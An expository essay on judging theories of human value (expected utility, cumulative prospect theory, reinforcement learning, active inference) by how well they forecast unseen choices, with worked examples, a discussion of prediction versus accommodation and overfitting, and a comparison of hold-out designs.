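# Testing theories of human value by what they predict in advance

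## The four theories and what each says about choice

A formal theory of value explains what makes an option attractive to a person and how that attraction produces a choice. Four of the best known come from different fields. Expected utility theory comes from economics and philosophy, and psychologists developed prospect theory to address its problems in describing how real people choose. Reinforcement learning models describe how people learn an option's worth from the rewards it brings. Predictive processing describes the brain as predicting its own sensory input and acting to make those predictions come true. Researchers mostly judge these theories by how closely they match choices already on record. Predicting choices the modeller has not seen is harder and more informative, and it first requires knowing what information each theory takes as input.

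Each theory requires different information to predict the same choice. Suppose option A pays 3 for certain, and option B pays 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* used this problem as a scaled-down version of a classic one with payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000. B has the higher expected value, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, but people need not care only about averages. To predict the choice from expected utility theory, a forecaster must know how much more the person wants 4 than 3, and how consistently they act on what they want. For prospect theory, the forecaster also needs the starting point from which the person counts gains and losses, and the way they distort probabilities. For a reinforcement learning model, the forecaster needs a record of what happened when the person tried A and B before. For predictive processing, the forecaster must specify which outcomes the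 person expects, in a technical sense, to get.

### Expected utility and the softmax rule

The expected utility of an option is

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the option's i-th possible outcome, $p_i$ the probability of that outcome, and $u(x_i)$ its utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers it. Utility need not rise in step with money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further coin is worth less to someone who already has many.

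If $u(0)=0$, A is worth $u(3)$ and B is worth $0.8\,u(4)$, so the person chooses A when 3 has more than 80% of the utility of 4. Knowing that the person prefers 4 to 3 and 3 to nothing isn't enough to predict the choice; the forecaster needs the distances between the utilities. A common shortcut is to assume a curve such as $u(x)=x^r$, where a smaller $r$ means that utility flattens faster. The choice then switches at about $r=0.78$. With $r=1$ the person takes the gamble, but with $r=0.5$, the square root, A scores 1.73 and B scores 1.60, so the person takes the sure thing.

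That is still only a ranking, and it implies that the same person picks A every single time. Real people waver. Modellers therefore add a response rule, the part of a model that turns values into choice probabilities, and the usual one is the softmax (or logit) rule:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\beta V_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j}}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability of choosing option $k$, $V_k$ is the value the theory assigns to it (in this case its expected utility), and the sum runs over all the available options. The parameter $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choice follows value. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always picking the option with the highest value. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues use this same rule for expected utility in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*.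 For the square-root person above, $\beta=1$ gives a 47% chance of taking the gamble and $\beta=10$ gives 21%.

The softmax rule adds predictions of its own. If both payoffs are multiplied by a thousand and nothing else changes, A still beats B in the same proportion, but the gap between their utilities grows, and at $\beta=1$ the chance of gambling drops from 47% to about 1.5%. That drop comes from the softmax rule, not from expected utility theory, so a forecast that fails here may have failed because of the response rule rather than the theory of value. Utility also has no natural unit, because multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves every ranking intact. In the softmax rule, a tenfold larger utility scale has the same effect as a tenfold larger $\beta$, so we can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

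Whether a failed forecast counts against a theory depends on what the theory is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes normative theories, about how people should decide, from descriptive theories, about how they do decide, and from predictive theories, which may get the psychology wrong as long as they get the choices right. Expected utility theory has been used in all three ways. Evidence that people don't choose as it predicts does not settle whether they should choose that way.

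The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes a modest and a bolder version of the descriptive reading. The modest claim is that people choose as if they were weighing utilities by probabilities. This follows mathematically from a few axioms about preference, including transitivity (anyone who prefers a to b and b to c prefers a to c) and independence (mixing the same third lottery into two options doesn't change their order). A pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953 violates independence. The bolder claim is that degrees of belief and desire really exist in the mind and produce the choice. Choice data can test the modest claim directly, while a brain scan that found no utilities would count only against the bolder one.

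### Cumulative prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, make two changes to the expected utility formula. People value gains and losses from a reference point, not final wealth, and they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of a probability:

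$$V = \sum_i \pi_i\,v(x_i), \qquad v(x)=\begin{cases} x^{a} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{a} & x<0\end{cases}$$

In this formula $x_i$ is a gain or loss relative to the reference point, $v$ is the value function, $a$ sets how quickly it flattens, and $\lambda$ is loss aversion, the factor by which a loss outweighs a gain of the same size. (The original allows a different exponent for losses, but the two estimates came out the same.) The decision weights $\pi_i$ come from a weighting function,

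$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

in which $p$ is a probability and $\gamma$ sets the distortion. At $\gamma=1$ there is none; below 1, the curve inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. Losses have a parameter of their own, $\delta$, in the place of $\gamma$.

The theory is called "cumulative" because $w$ applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, not to each outcome's probability separately. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die, winning the number shown if it is even and losing that number if it is odd. The gain of 6 gets the weight $w(1/6)$. The gain of 4 gets $w(1/3)-w(1/6)$, the extra weight from widening "at least 6" to "at least 4", and the gain of 2 gets $w(1/2)-w(1/3)$. The losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. With these weights, the theory never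 assigns a higher value to an option that is plainly worse, which the 1979 version could do unless people first discarded such options.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters separately for 25 graduate students. The median values were $a=0.88$, $\lambda=2.25$, $\gamma=0.61$ and $\delta=0.69$. With a reference point of zero, both options in the opening choice are gains. The sure 3 is worth $3^{0.88}=2.63$. The weight on an 80% chance is only 0.61, so the gamble is worth $0.61\times 4^{0.88}$, or about 2.06, and the theory predicts the sure 3. This prediction depends on the weighting, because with the same value function and undistorted probabilities the gamble would be worth 2.71 and would be chosen instead. The two theories can therefore predict the same choice for different reasons, one through a strongly curved utility function and the other through the reduced weight on the 80%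 chance.

The reference point matters just as much. Suppose the person already regards the 4 as theirs. Option A is now a sure loss of 1, worth −2.25, and Option B is a 20% chance of losing 4, worth about −1.96. The gamble now ranks higher, although the money, probabilities and parameters haven't changed. Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of framing tells a forecaster which reference point a person will adopt. A forecaster must therefore choose one and write it down before predicting. They must also add a response rule, because $V$ only ranks the options. Softmax with $\beta=1$, for example, turns the gap in $V$ in the zero-reference case into a 36% chance of gambling.

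Its inventors offered it as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", so the fact that a perfectly rational person would choose differently doesn't count against it. Wrong predictions about what people do would count against it, and it couldn't then be defended as an account of how people should choose.

### Reinforcement learning

Now remove the description. The person faces two unlabelled buttons, presses one, sees what it pays, and presses again. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out the standard model for tasks of this kind. Each option $k$ has a learned value $Q$, and after every choice of that option the value moves part of the way towards the reward just received:

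$$Q_{t+1}(k) = Q_t(k) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_t - Q_t(k)\bigr]$$

The subscript $t$ is the trial number, $r_t$ is the reward on trial $t$, and the bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the person had learned to expect. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the value. Choice then follows the softmax rule, with $Q$ in place of $V$.

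The equation has no term for a stated probability such as "80% chance of 4". If both values start at zero, as they do in the simplest version, the model gives even odds on the first press whatever the experimenter has announced. After that, its predictions depend on the person's past presses and payoffs, including their order. Let $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=1$, and suppose the person has pressed A once and B twice. A's value is 0.9. If B paid 4 and then nothing, its value rose to 1.2 and fell to 0.84, and the chance of pressing B next is 49%. If B paid nothing and then 4, the total winnings are the same, but B's value is 1.2 and the chance is 57%.

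This sensitivity persists even after long experience. B's value eventually hovers around its true average of 3.2, but at this learning rate one failure lowers it from 3.2 to 2.24, well below A's 3. Forecasting the fiftieth trial therefore requires the outcomes of the last few trials, and a forecaster who has only the payoff table must simulate many possible histories and average over them.

These models have a mixed status because they have different origins. The update rule above, named after Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, began as a reasonable guess at a process that would reproduce observed behaviour. Related algorithms such as Q-learning came from computer science, where they were designed to make artificial agents learn. Wilson and Collins recount that researchers later connected these algorithms to human and animal behaviour and to brain function. A modeller may therefore claim only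 that choices shift with feedback in this way, which a sequence of choices can test. A modeller may also claim that the brain computes something like the prediction error, which requires neural recordings to test. A single described gamble with no feedback doesn't fairly test either claim.

### Predictive processing

Active inference is the mathematical form of predictive processing that deals with choice. It starts from the premise that a living thing must keep its sensations within a range it can survive. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with an internal model that predicts what it will sense. The model has an optimistic bias that makes it rate preferred outcomes as more likely, so in this scheme wanting something means expecting it. The surprise of an outcome $o$ is defined as $-\ln p(o)$, which is large when the model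 gave the outcome a low probability, whether or not the agent feels surprised. Acting to avoid surprise therefore amounts to acting to get what one prefers.

For a choice among plans, the quantity to minimise is the expected free energy $G$. In a common form it is

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\bigl[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\bigl[H[p(o\mid s)]\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a plan of action (not the decision weight of the previous theory), $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the agent's forecast of what it will observe under that plan, and $P^*(o)$ is the preference distribution, the prior expectations that stand in for wants. The first term, called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast lies from the preferences. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty $H$ about observations given the hidden state of the world $s$. Versions for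 agents that are still learning subtract a further term for novelty, as *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) does, and give each policy a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$. That is the softmax rule again, with low $G$ in the role of high value.

For the opening choice, suppose the person's preference distribution puts 0.5 on getting 4, 0.4 on getting 3 and 0.1 on getting nothing. The sure 3 has a surprise of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, while the gamble's surprise averages 1.02, so on expected surprise alone the person leans towards the sure 3. But the divergence in the formula equals expected surprise minus the uncertainty of the forecast. The sure 3 has no uncertainty, whereas the gamble's is 0.50, which lowers its $G$ to 0.51 and makes it the more likely choice, with a probability of 60%. (Ambiguity is zero for both options, since the person simply sees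 the payout.) This subtraction can be read as credit for gaining information. *EcoNet* (2025), an application of active inference to household energy use, rewrites the same quantity as information gain plus a preference term that it labels expected utility, and playing the gamble does reveal how it turns out. Whether people choose gambles for that reason is an empirical question. Since "minimise expected surprise" and "minimise expected free energy" can point to different options, a forecaster has to say which one is being tested.

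The numbers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are made up, which is a problem for anyone who wants a forecast. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution. They also leave open how an agent chooses an action from its policy probabilities. It can follow the single most probable policy, or add up the probabilities of all policies that recommend each action and take the action with the largest total. Their simulations use the second method, which always picks the most probable action, whereas the $e^{-G}$ rule would pick it 60% of the time.

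Da Costa and colleagues distinguish active inference as a normative principle, which they derive from assumptions about any system that persists over time, from active inference as a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations and physiology by which brains carry out the principle. The process theory predicts neural activity, so recordings can test it. The principle is much harder to refute. When a forecast of choices fails, its defenders can reply that the modeller specified the wrong preferences or the wrong internal model, and formally they will be right, so a fair test with choices has to test one fully specified model.

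### Value learning

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their behaviour or judgements so that an AI system can act on it. Such a system can observe people's choices but not their utilities, so it has to assume how the two are linked. Designers borrow theories of choice, including the softmax rule, because they supply that link. Peterson and colleagues note that quantitative models of human decisions matter more as automated systems interact more closely with people. The values a system infers depend on the theory it uses. Suppose someone repeatedly takes the sure 3 over the 80% chance. Under expected utility with a power curve, the system will conclude that the value of extra money falls quickly for this person. Under prospect theory, the same choices fit someone who values money almost in proportion and underrates an 80% chance. A financial adviser would respect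 the first as a taste but might want to correct the second as a mistake. If the theory predicts people's choices badly, the values inferred from it are suspect too.

### Fit, forecast and overfitting

All four theories have parameters, adjustable numbers such as $r$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Modellers usually set these to the values that best reproduce a set of observed choices. Fit is how closely the model matches those same choices. A forecast is a numerical prediction that its author fixes before seeing the outcome. Testing on held-out data falls between the two, because the choices may already exist but the modeller uses them only to check the model, not to build or tune it.

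An invented example shows why the difference matters. Twenty people choose between a sure 3 and a gamble on 4, and the experimenter varies the chance of winning. Two of them gamble when the chance is 60%, six at 70%, seven at 80% and fourteen at 90%. The best-fitting straight line misses these four results by about five percentage points on average, while a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all of them exactly. If the chance of winning rises to 100%, the gamble becomes a sure 4 and practically everyone will take it. The straight line predicts that 83% will, and the cubic predicts 180%, which is impossible.

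The second modeller has overfitted by making the curve follow chance features of this sample. The nearly flat stretch between 70% and 80% would have looked different if a couple of people had chosen differently. Extra parameters make overfitting easier, and Wilson and Collins warn that overly complex models tend to overfit and generalise poorly. Theories of value can overfit too, in less obvious ways. For gambles that involve only gains, prospect theory with $\gamma=1$ and a reference point of zero is expected utility with a power curve. Letting $\gamma$ vary therefore makes the best fit at least as good, whether or not anyone distorts probabilities.

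Erev and colleagues set out to capture 14 known quirks of choice in a single model. They point out that with so many possible mechanisms and ways of combining them, it is not very difficult to find some combination that fits all 14. Their main safeguard was to estimate models on one set of choice problems and compare them on a second set that nobody had yet observed. Peterson and colleagues used a single large collection, fitting models to about 9,000 problems and scoring them on about 1,000 others. Both designs penalise overfitting, but only the first guarantees that no modeller could have seen the test data in advance.

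## Why a good fit proves little, and what a theory must commit to beforehand

Kahneman and Tversky already knew about the Allais pattern when they built prospect theory. Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates a fact if its author designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without being designed to. Since the nineteenth century they have argued about whether a predicted fact supports a theory more than an accommodated one. The answer affects how much credit prospect theory, or any other theory of value, deserves for explaining the anomalies that prompted it.

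### Prediction and accommodation

Karl Popper objected to theories that no observation could contradict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes his contrast between the theories of Marx and Freud, whose supporters could always adjust their explanations after the event, and Einstein's relativity, which made specific predictions that might have turned out false. Imre Lakatos extended the idea to whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core that its supporters never give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when observations contradict its predictions. It makes progress if each adjusted version predicts some new and unexpected fact and some of those predictions come true.

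By this standard, the Allais pattern does not support prospect theory, because everyone in the field knew about it by 1979. Predicting a pattern of choices that nobody had yet recorded would support it. Active inference fits Lakatos's description rather well. Its core is the claim that agents minimise expected free energy, and the preference distribution belongs to the protective belt of assumptions that can be revised. Lakatos would allow a modeller to change the assumed preferences after a failed forecast, provided that the new ones also predict choices nobody has seen.

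However, a rule that counts only facts discovered after a theory was proposed gives odd results. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure for a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory gets wrong, but astronomers already knew about the drift. Einstein had not used it to build his theory, so it seems perverse to deny him the credit. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that it doesn't matter when people learned of a fact, and that the problem is ad hoc adjustment. In one of his examples, a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC is shown fossils and adds that God put some pretty pictures in the rocks. The amended doctrine entails the fossils exactly, but nobody should think that this makes it as well supported as Darwin's theory.

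Scientists also use data to build theories in legitimate ways. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist who accepts the theory can shine the light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The bands are excellent evidence for that wavelength but not for the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support, meaning that the data favour this version of the theory for anyone who already accepts the theory in general. If the physicist then keeps the wavelength fixed and correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result supports both the general theory and this version of it.

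Prospect theory's distortion parameter $\gamma$ is like the wavelength. To the extent that the choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students were used only to set $\gamma$ at 0.61, they show what $\gamma$ is if prospect theory is right, but they don't show that the theory is right. Four parameters can't be adjusted to fit every possible pattern in dozens of choices, so some of the agreement may also support the theory. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.61 and the theory then correctly predicts another group's choices, that success supports both the theory and the value of $\gamma$.

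Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that Worrall treats two tests as one. The first is whether the theorist actually used the fact to build the theory, and the second is whether the theory has a free parameter that could be adjusted to fit it. Anyone can look for free parameters in the equations, but outsiders can rarely establish what influenced a theorist. Schindler therefore thinks that facts unknown at the time are stronger evidence after all, since nobody can have tailored a theory to them. He also surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred new predictions to explanations of known facts, but the social scientists, who include most people who build theories of value, did not.

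The opposing view is that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason is what makes it more credible. Colin Howson offered a counterexample to the idea that data can't support a hypothesis built from them. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of all the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis is built from the data, and the data support it very well.

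Howson's view still penalises flexible theories. Suppose one theory entails an observation outright, while an equally plausible rival entails it only once a free parameter is set to the right value. The rival with that value set is more specific than the rival with the value left open, so it was less probable to begin with, and the observation can't make it more probable than the first theory. On Howson's view, the Allais pattern supports prospect theory exactly as much as it would have if Kahneman and Tversky had never heard of it. But the theory's free parameters still reduce that support, since only some of their values produce the pattern.

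Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, go some way towards reconciling the two sides. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, and Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data first and builds a theory to fit. The data contain noise, so Annie may have overfitted. Penny's success is evidence that she did not. But if we can inspect both theories, we may be able to estimate the danger directly. One way is the Akaike criterion,

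$$\ln L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The result estimates how well the model will predict new data. Once Penny and Annie both have such a score, it no longer matters who saw what and when.

Prediction matters most when readers can't see how the author arrived at the theory, and readers of a new theory of value usually can't. They can count the parameters in the published equation, but they don't know how many other equations the author tried and dropped.

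Most philosophers now accept some moderate version of this view, in which prediction is a sign of another good quality, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives a reason to favor accommodation. A scientist who already has a theory has a motive to fake data that confirm it, and that motive is absent when the data are collected before the theory exists. A forecast can avoid this problem and keep the advantage of prediction if the forecaster is not involved in collecting the outcomes.

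### What a good fit leaves out

A reader who knows only that a theory fits the data cannot tell how strongly the fit supports it. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, say the reader also needs to know what outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those out, and how likely other outcomes were in the first place.

Some theories allow more patterns of choice than others. Suppose a person chooses between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, and then between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. There are four possible pairs of answers, but expected utility theory allows only two, in which the person goes for the 3 both times or the 4 both times. This is because dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option stays ahead. Prospect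 theory, with a reference point of zero, allows more than two pairs.

| First choice | Second choice | Expected utility | Prospect theory, $\gamma$ at most 1 | Prospect theory, any $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3 | 25% chance of 3 | fits | fits | fits |
| 80% chance of 4 | 20% chance of 4 | fits | fits | fits |
| Sure 3 | 20% chance of 4 | cannot fit | fits | fits |
| 80% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | cannot fit | cannot fit | fits |

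The third row violates the independence axiom in the same way as the Allais pattern, which prospect theory was developed to explain. The fourth row reverses both choices, and prospect theory can fit that too, with $\gamma=1.5$ and a linear value function. So if a modeller can choose any $\gamma$ after seeing the answers, a perfect fit to one person's two choices is no evidence for the theory, because it would have fitted whatever the person chose. Limiting $\gamma$ to 1 or less rules out one of the four possible pairs of choices. Economists have turned this kind of count into a measure called restrictiveness.

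The precision of the data matters because a theory may rule out an outcome that the data can't exclude. If 13 out of 20 people take the sure 3, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. This result is consistent with a theory that predicts a majority for the sure option, but also with one that predicts a narrow majority for the gamble. A good fit also proves little if other outcomes were unlikely to begin with. Nearly everyone prefers a sure 4 to a sure 3, so a theory that predicts this preference rules out only an outcome that nobody expected.

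Roberts and Pashler recommend working out which outcomes a theory forbids, measuring how firmly the data agree with the theory, and checking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted it. They could find no theory in psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and led to demonstrable progress. Vanpaemel (2020) says in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory might plausibly have failed.

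### When the richer theory forecasts worse

Flexibility can also do practical harm. In *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice*, Stahl (2017) compared expected utility with rank-dependent expected utility, which adds decision weights and so can never fit worse. For gains, rank-dependent expected utility is the same model as cumulative prospect theory. Stahl used an experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme in which 80 people each made 100 choices between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. He estimated each person's parameters from the first 50 choices, held them fixed, and forecast the other 50.

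Stahl reports total log-likelihoods, which the table converts into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option the person chose. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Model | Parameters per person | First 50 choices (fit) | Last 50 choices (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Rank-dependent, symmetric weighting | 4 | 69.4% | 64.9% |
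| Rank-dependent, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting | 4 | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Rank-dependent, two-parameter weighting | 5 | 70.5% | 62.2% |

The ranking reverses completely. The Akaike criterion would not have given any warning either. If we apply it to Stahl's first-half figures, it puts expected utility last and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting first, at −1,816 against −1,759. (The criterion is only approximate in small samples.)

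Overfitting is one explanation, but people may also have started choosing differently halfway through. For just over half of them, even the expected utility parameters estimated from the first half of their choices failed a statistical test on the second half. So Stahl simulated people whose behaviour never changes. When the simulated people followed expected utility, the rank-dependent models forecast worse at every sample size he tried, from 25 choices to 200. With 25 choices, expected utility also forecast better when the simulated people distorted probabilities, because 25 choices are too few to estimate the true model's parameters.

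Even a true model can forecast poorly from a small sample, because its parameters may be estimated with large errors. In simulations of people who did not distort probabilities, the true parameter was 1, but the typical error in estimating it from 50 choices under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting was 0.93. That error is more than twice the 0.39 difference between no distortion and their published estimate of 0.61. A poor forecast from a small sample may therefore be a good reason not to use a model, but only weak evidence that it is false.

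Stahl advises using expected utility rather than a rank-dependent model unless there are about 200 choices per person, but this threshold depends on how one scores the forecasts. He writes that, for a forecaster who thinks the two theories equally likely to be true, expected utility does better on both of his scores up to 200 choices. His figures support this for the quadratic score, which compares the forecast probabilities with how often people chose each option. But on log-likelihood, his other score, two of the three rank-dependent models are already ahead at 100 choices, and all three are ahead at 200.

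He also tried a compromise, using the richer model only for people whom it fit significantly better. In the Hey and Orme data, this beat expected utility on log-likelihood for both four-parameter models. It did not do so for the five-parameter model, and expected utility still scored better in every comparison on the quadratic score.

### What to settle before forecasting

Stahl could run this comparison because he had written every model out in full, down to the probability of each choice. Many theories of behaviour are not written out this fully. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes the "1–800 critique", which holds that published descriptions of popular models are so unclear that they should come with a US toll-free (1–800) number for readers to call for help working out what the model predicts and when it applies. The paper also notes that exams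 in the exact sciences typically ask students to predict the outcome of an experiment, while exams in the behavioural sciences ask them to show that they understand a concept. *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) describes a similar problem. In much research, the theory doesn't strongly imply any particular hypothesis and only suggests where to look for effects that would support it.

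To make predictions without further guidance, a forecaster has to write down five things in advance: what counts as an outcome, the reference point, the parameter values or their distribution, the response rule, and the kinds of choice the theory covers.

A modeller can change what a theory predicts by redefining the outcomes, even when the experimenter pays out sums of money. Suppose that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a sure 3. If the modeller treats "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome with a utility of −2, and otherwise sets utility equal to the money, the 80% chance of 4 is worth 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8, so the person takes the sure 3. The second choice has no sure thing to regret, so the 20% chance of 4 beats the 25% chance of 3 by 0.80 to 0.75. Expected utility theory now fits a pair of choices that it was supposed to rule out. Regret may well be real, but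 the modeller has to include it before seeing the choices.

Parameter values can come from earlier studies. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) treats the range of values that researchers consider plausible as part of the theory. Einsiedler took such ranges from a meta-analysis and used them, without further fitting, to predict the sure amounts that people in another experiment considered as good as various lotteries. Each model was scored on completeness, the share of the predictable variation that it captures out of sample. On average, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to that experiment, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting.

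A forecaster who uses a range of values must also say whether the range expresses uncertainty about one typical person or describes real differences among people. If it describes differences, the theory has to predict how widely people's answers will vary. Einsiedler found that neither expected utility nor disappointment aversion could produce as much variation as the experiment showed.

The response rule needs a scale as well as a formula. Stahl gave the worst prize a value of 0 and the best a value of 1 for the whole experiment. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox has argued for rescaling within each pair of lotteries, which changes how consistent the predicted choices are when little is at stake. Choices alone aren't enough to separate values from the response rule, so the forecaster has to fix the scale in advance.

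Forecasters would most often need help deciding which situations a theory covers. In one problem from Erev, Ert and colleagues' study, students chose between 7 shekels for certain and a gamble that paid 16.5 with a 1% chance and 6.9 otherwise. When students read these numbers on a screen, 85% took the gamble. When others learned about the options by drawing cards from two decks, only 25% did. They drew about 13 cards on average before choosing, so few of them can have seen the 16.5. Prospect theory assumes that people overweight small chances, which fits the first group but gives badly wrong predictions for the second. Expected utility theory, by contrast, can fit almost any choice people make from experience, given suitable assumptions about their beliefs, so the forecaster has to specify those assumptions in advance too.

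### One theory, two opposite choices

The reference point is the hardest of the five to settle for prospect theory. Suppose a firm offers its staff a choice of bonus: 500 for certain, or a coin toss for 1,000 or nothing. A worker whose reference point is zero treats both options as possible gains. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, used throughout this example, the sure 500 has a value of 237. The coin toss has a value of 184, using a weight of 0.42 for a 50% chance of a gain. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the worker will choose the sure 500.

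A worker who received 1,000 last year may instead measure gains and losses from that amount. The sure 500 is then a loss of 500, with a value of −534. The coin toss is an even chance of losing 1,000 or losing nothing, with a value of −446. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the worker will choose the coin toss.

A modeller who picks the reference point after seeing the choices can therefore explain whatever the staff do. If most take the sure 500, the modeller can say they saw the bonus as extra money, and if most toss the coin, that they felt entitled to what they got last year. Both explanations sound sensible, and neither requires changing the parameters.

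Now suppose the modeller writes down in advance that the reference point is last year's bonus, and adds the softmax rule with $\beta=10$ for amounts in thousands. Prospect theory then predicts that 23% of the staff who got nothing last year will toss the coin, and 88% of those who got 1,000. A version of expected utility theory based only on this year's bonus predicts the same percentage for both groups. If about half of each group tosses the coin, this version of prospect theory has failed.

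The modeller can still blame the reference point and suggest that the staff may have been comparing themselves with their colleagues. As Worrall notes, following the physicist Pierre Duhem, a theory has no observable consequences without further assumptions, so a failed forecast never shows whether the theory or an assumption was wrong. The modeller's suggestion is reasonable, but it was adopted to fit these results, so they can't also serve as evidence for it. Testing it requires a new forecast and a different group of staff.

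## Choosing what to hold out: trials, people, problems or whole domains

Researchers can test a theory about the firm's bonuses on the choices the same workers make next year, on the choices of different people offered the same bonus at another branch, or on choices made after the firm changes the amounts. A theory may forecast one of these well and another badly, so a claim that it predicts unseen choices means little until its author explains what was new about them.

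### Six kinds of unseen choice

The most common test, a random split of the data, is also one of the easiest to pass. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a common version called K-fold cross-validation, in which an analyst cuts the data into K parts and uses each part once as the test set. If the analyst splits the data by individual answer, the training and test sets contain the same people facing the same problems. A good score then shows that the model hasn't overfitted, but not that it would work for other people or problems.

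Holding out further trials by the same person, as Stahl did, tests whether the estimated parameters still describe that person a little later. Holding out whole people tests the broader claim that the parameters are typical of the group. But if the new people face the old problems, the forecaster doesn't need a theory of value, because a lookup table of the average answer to each problem will predict about as well as any method that uses only the problem. Liang recommends such tables for estimating the best achievable accuracy.

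The lookup table fails on new problems of the same kind because it has no entry for them. The forecaster needs a formula that connects the new problems to the old ones. Erev and colleagues held out problems, as did Peterson and colleagues. But if the test problems are drawn at random from the same large collection as the others, many will closely resemble ones the modeller has already used, and a flexible method can do well by interpolating.

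Testing on a new population, such as another country or age group, shows whether the parameters hold beyond the people whose choices were used to estimate them. Predicting choices in a whole new domain is usually harder still. For example, using values estimated from a person's choices between gambles to predict how they will share money with a stranger assumes that the first kind of choice reveals something about the second.

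The boundary between domains can be unclear. Health insurance and investment portfolios both involve risk, but people may approach them differently. *Pure Risk* (2026) proposes a model in which people follow expected utility within each domain while their attitudes to risk differ between domains. It includes a test that uses people's choices to determine whether two prizes belong to the same domain. If they do, an analyst may use risk aversion estimated from insurance to predict investments; otherwise, the analyst has to estimate it again.

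The most demanding forecasts are about how people behave after the rules change. The economist Daniel McFadden made one when he predicted demand for San Francisco's BART rail system before it opened. A model can forecast accurately for years by extending past habits and still fail when the options change. If the firm raises its sure bonus from 500 to 600, a model that only records how often staff toss the coin predicts no change. Prospect theory, with the parameters used earlier, predicts that among staff who got nothing last year, the share tossing the coin will fall from 23% to 10%.

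This order is only a rough guide to difficulty. The same lotteries in a new country can be easier to forecast than new lotteries, as the evidence below shows.

### Estimating in one design and predicting in another

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, describe a deliberately harder hold-out procedure called the generalization criterion. The researcher divides the experimental conditions, rather than the answers, into a calibration design and a generalization design. The researcher estimates each model's parameters using the calibration design, checks that the estimates are precise, and then computes every model's predictions for the generalization design without refitting. If the predictions are nearly the same, the researcher has to choose other conditions, because these can't distinguish between the models.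 Otherwise the researcher selects the model with the smallest prediction error, however many parameters it has.

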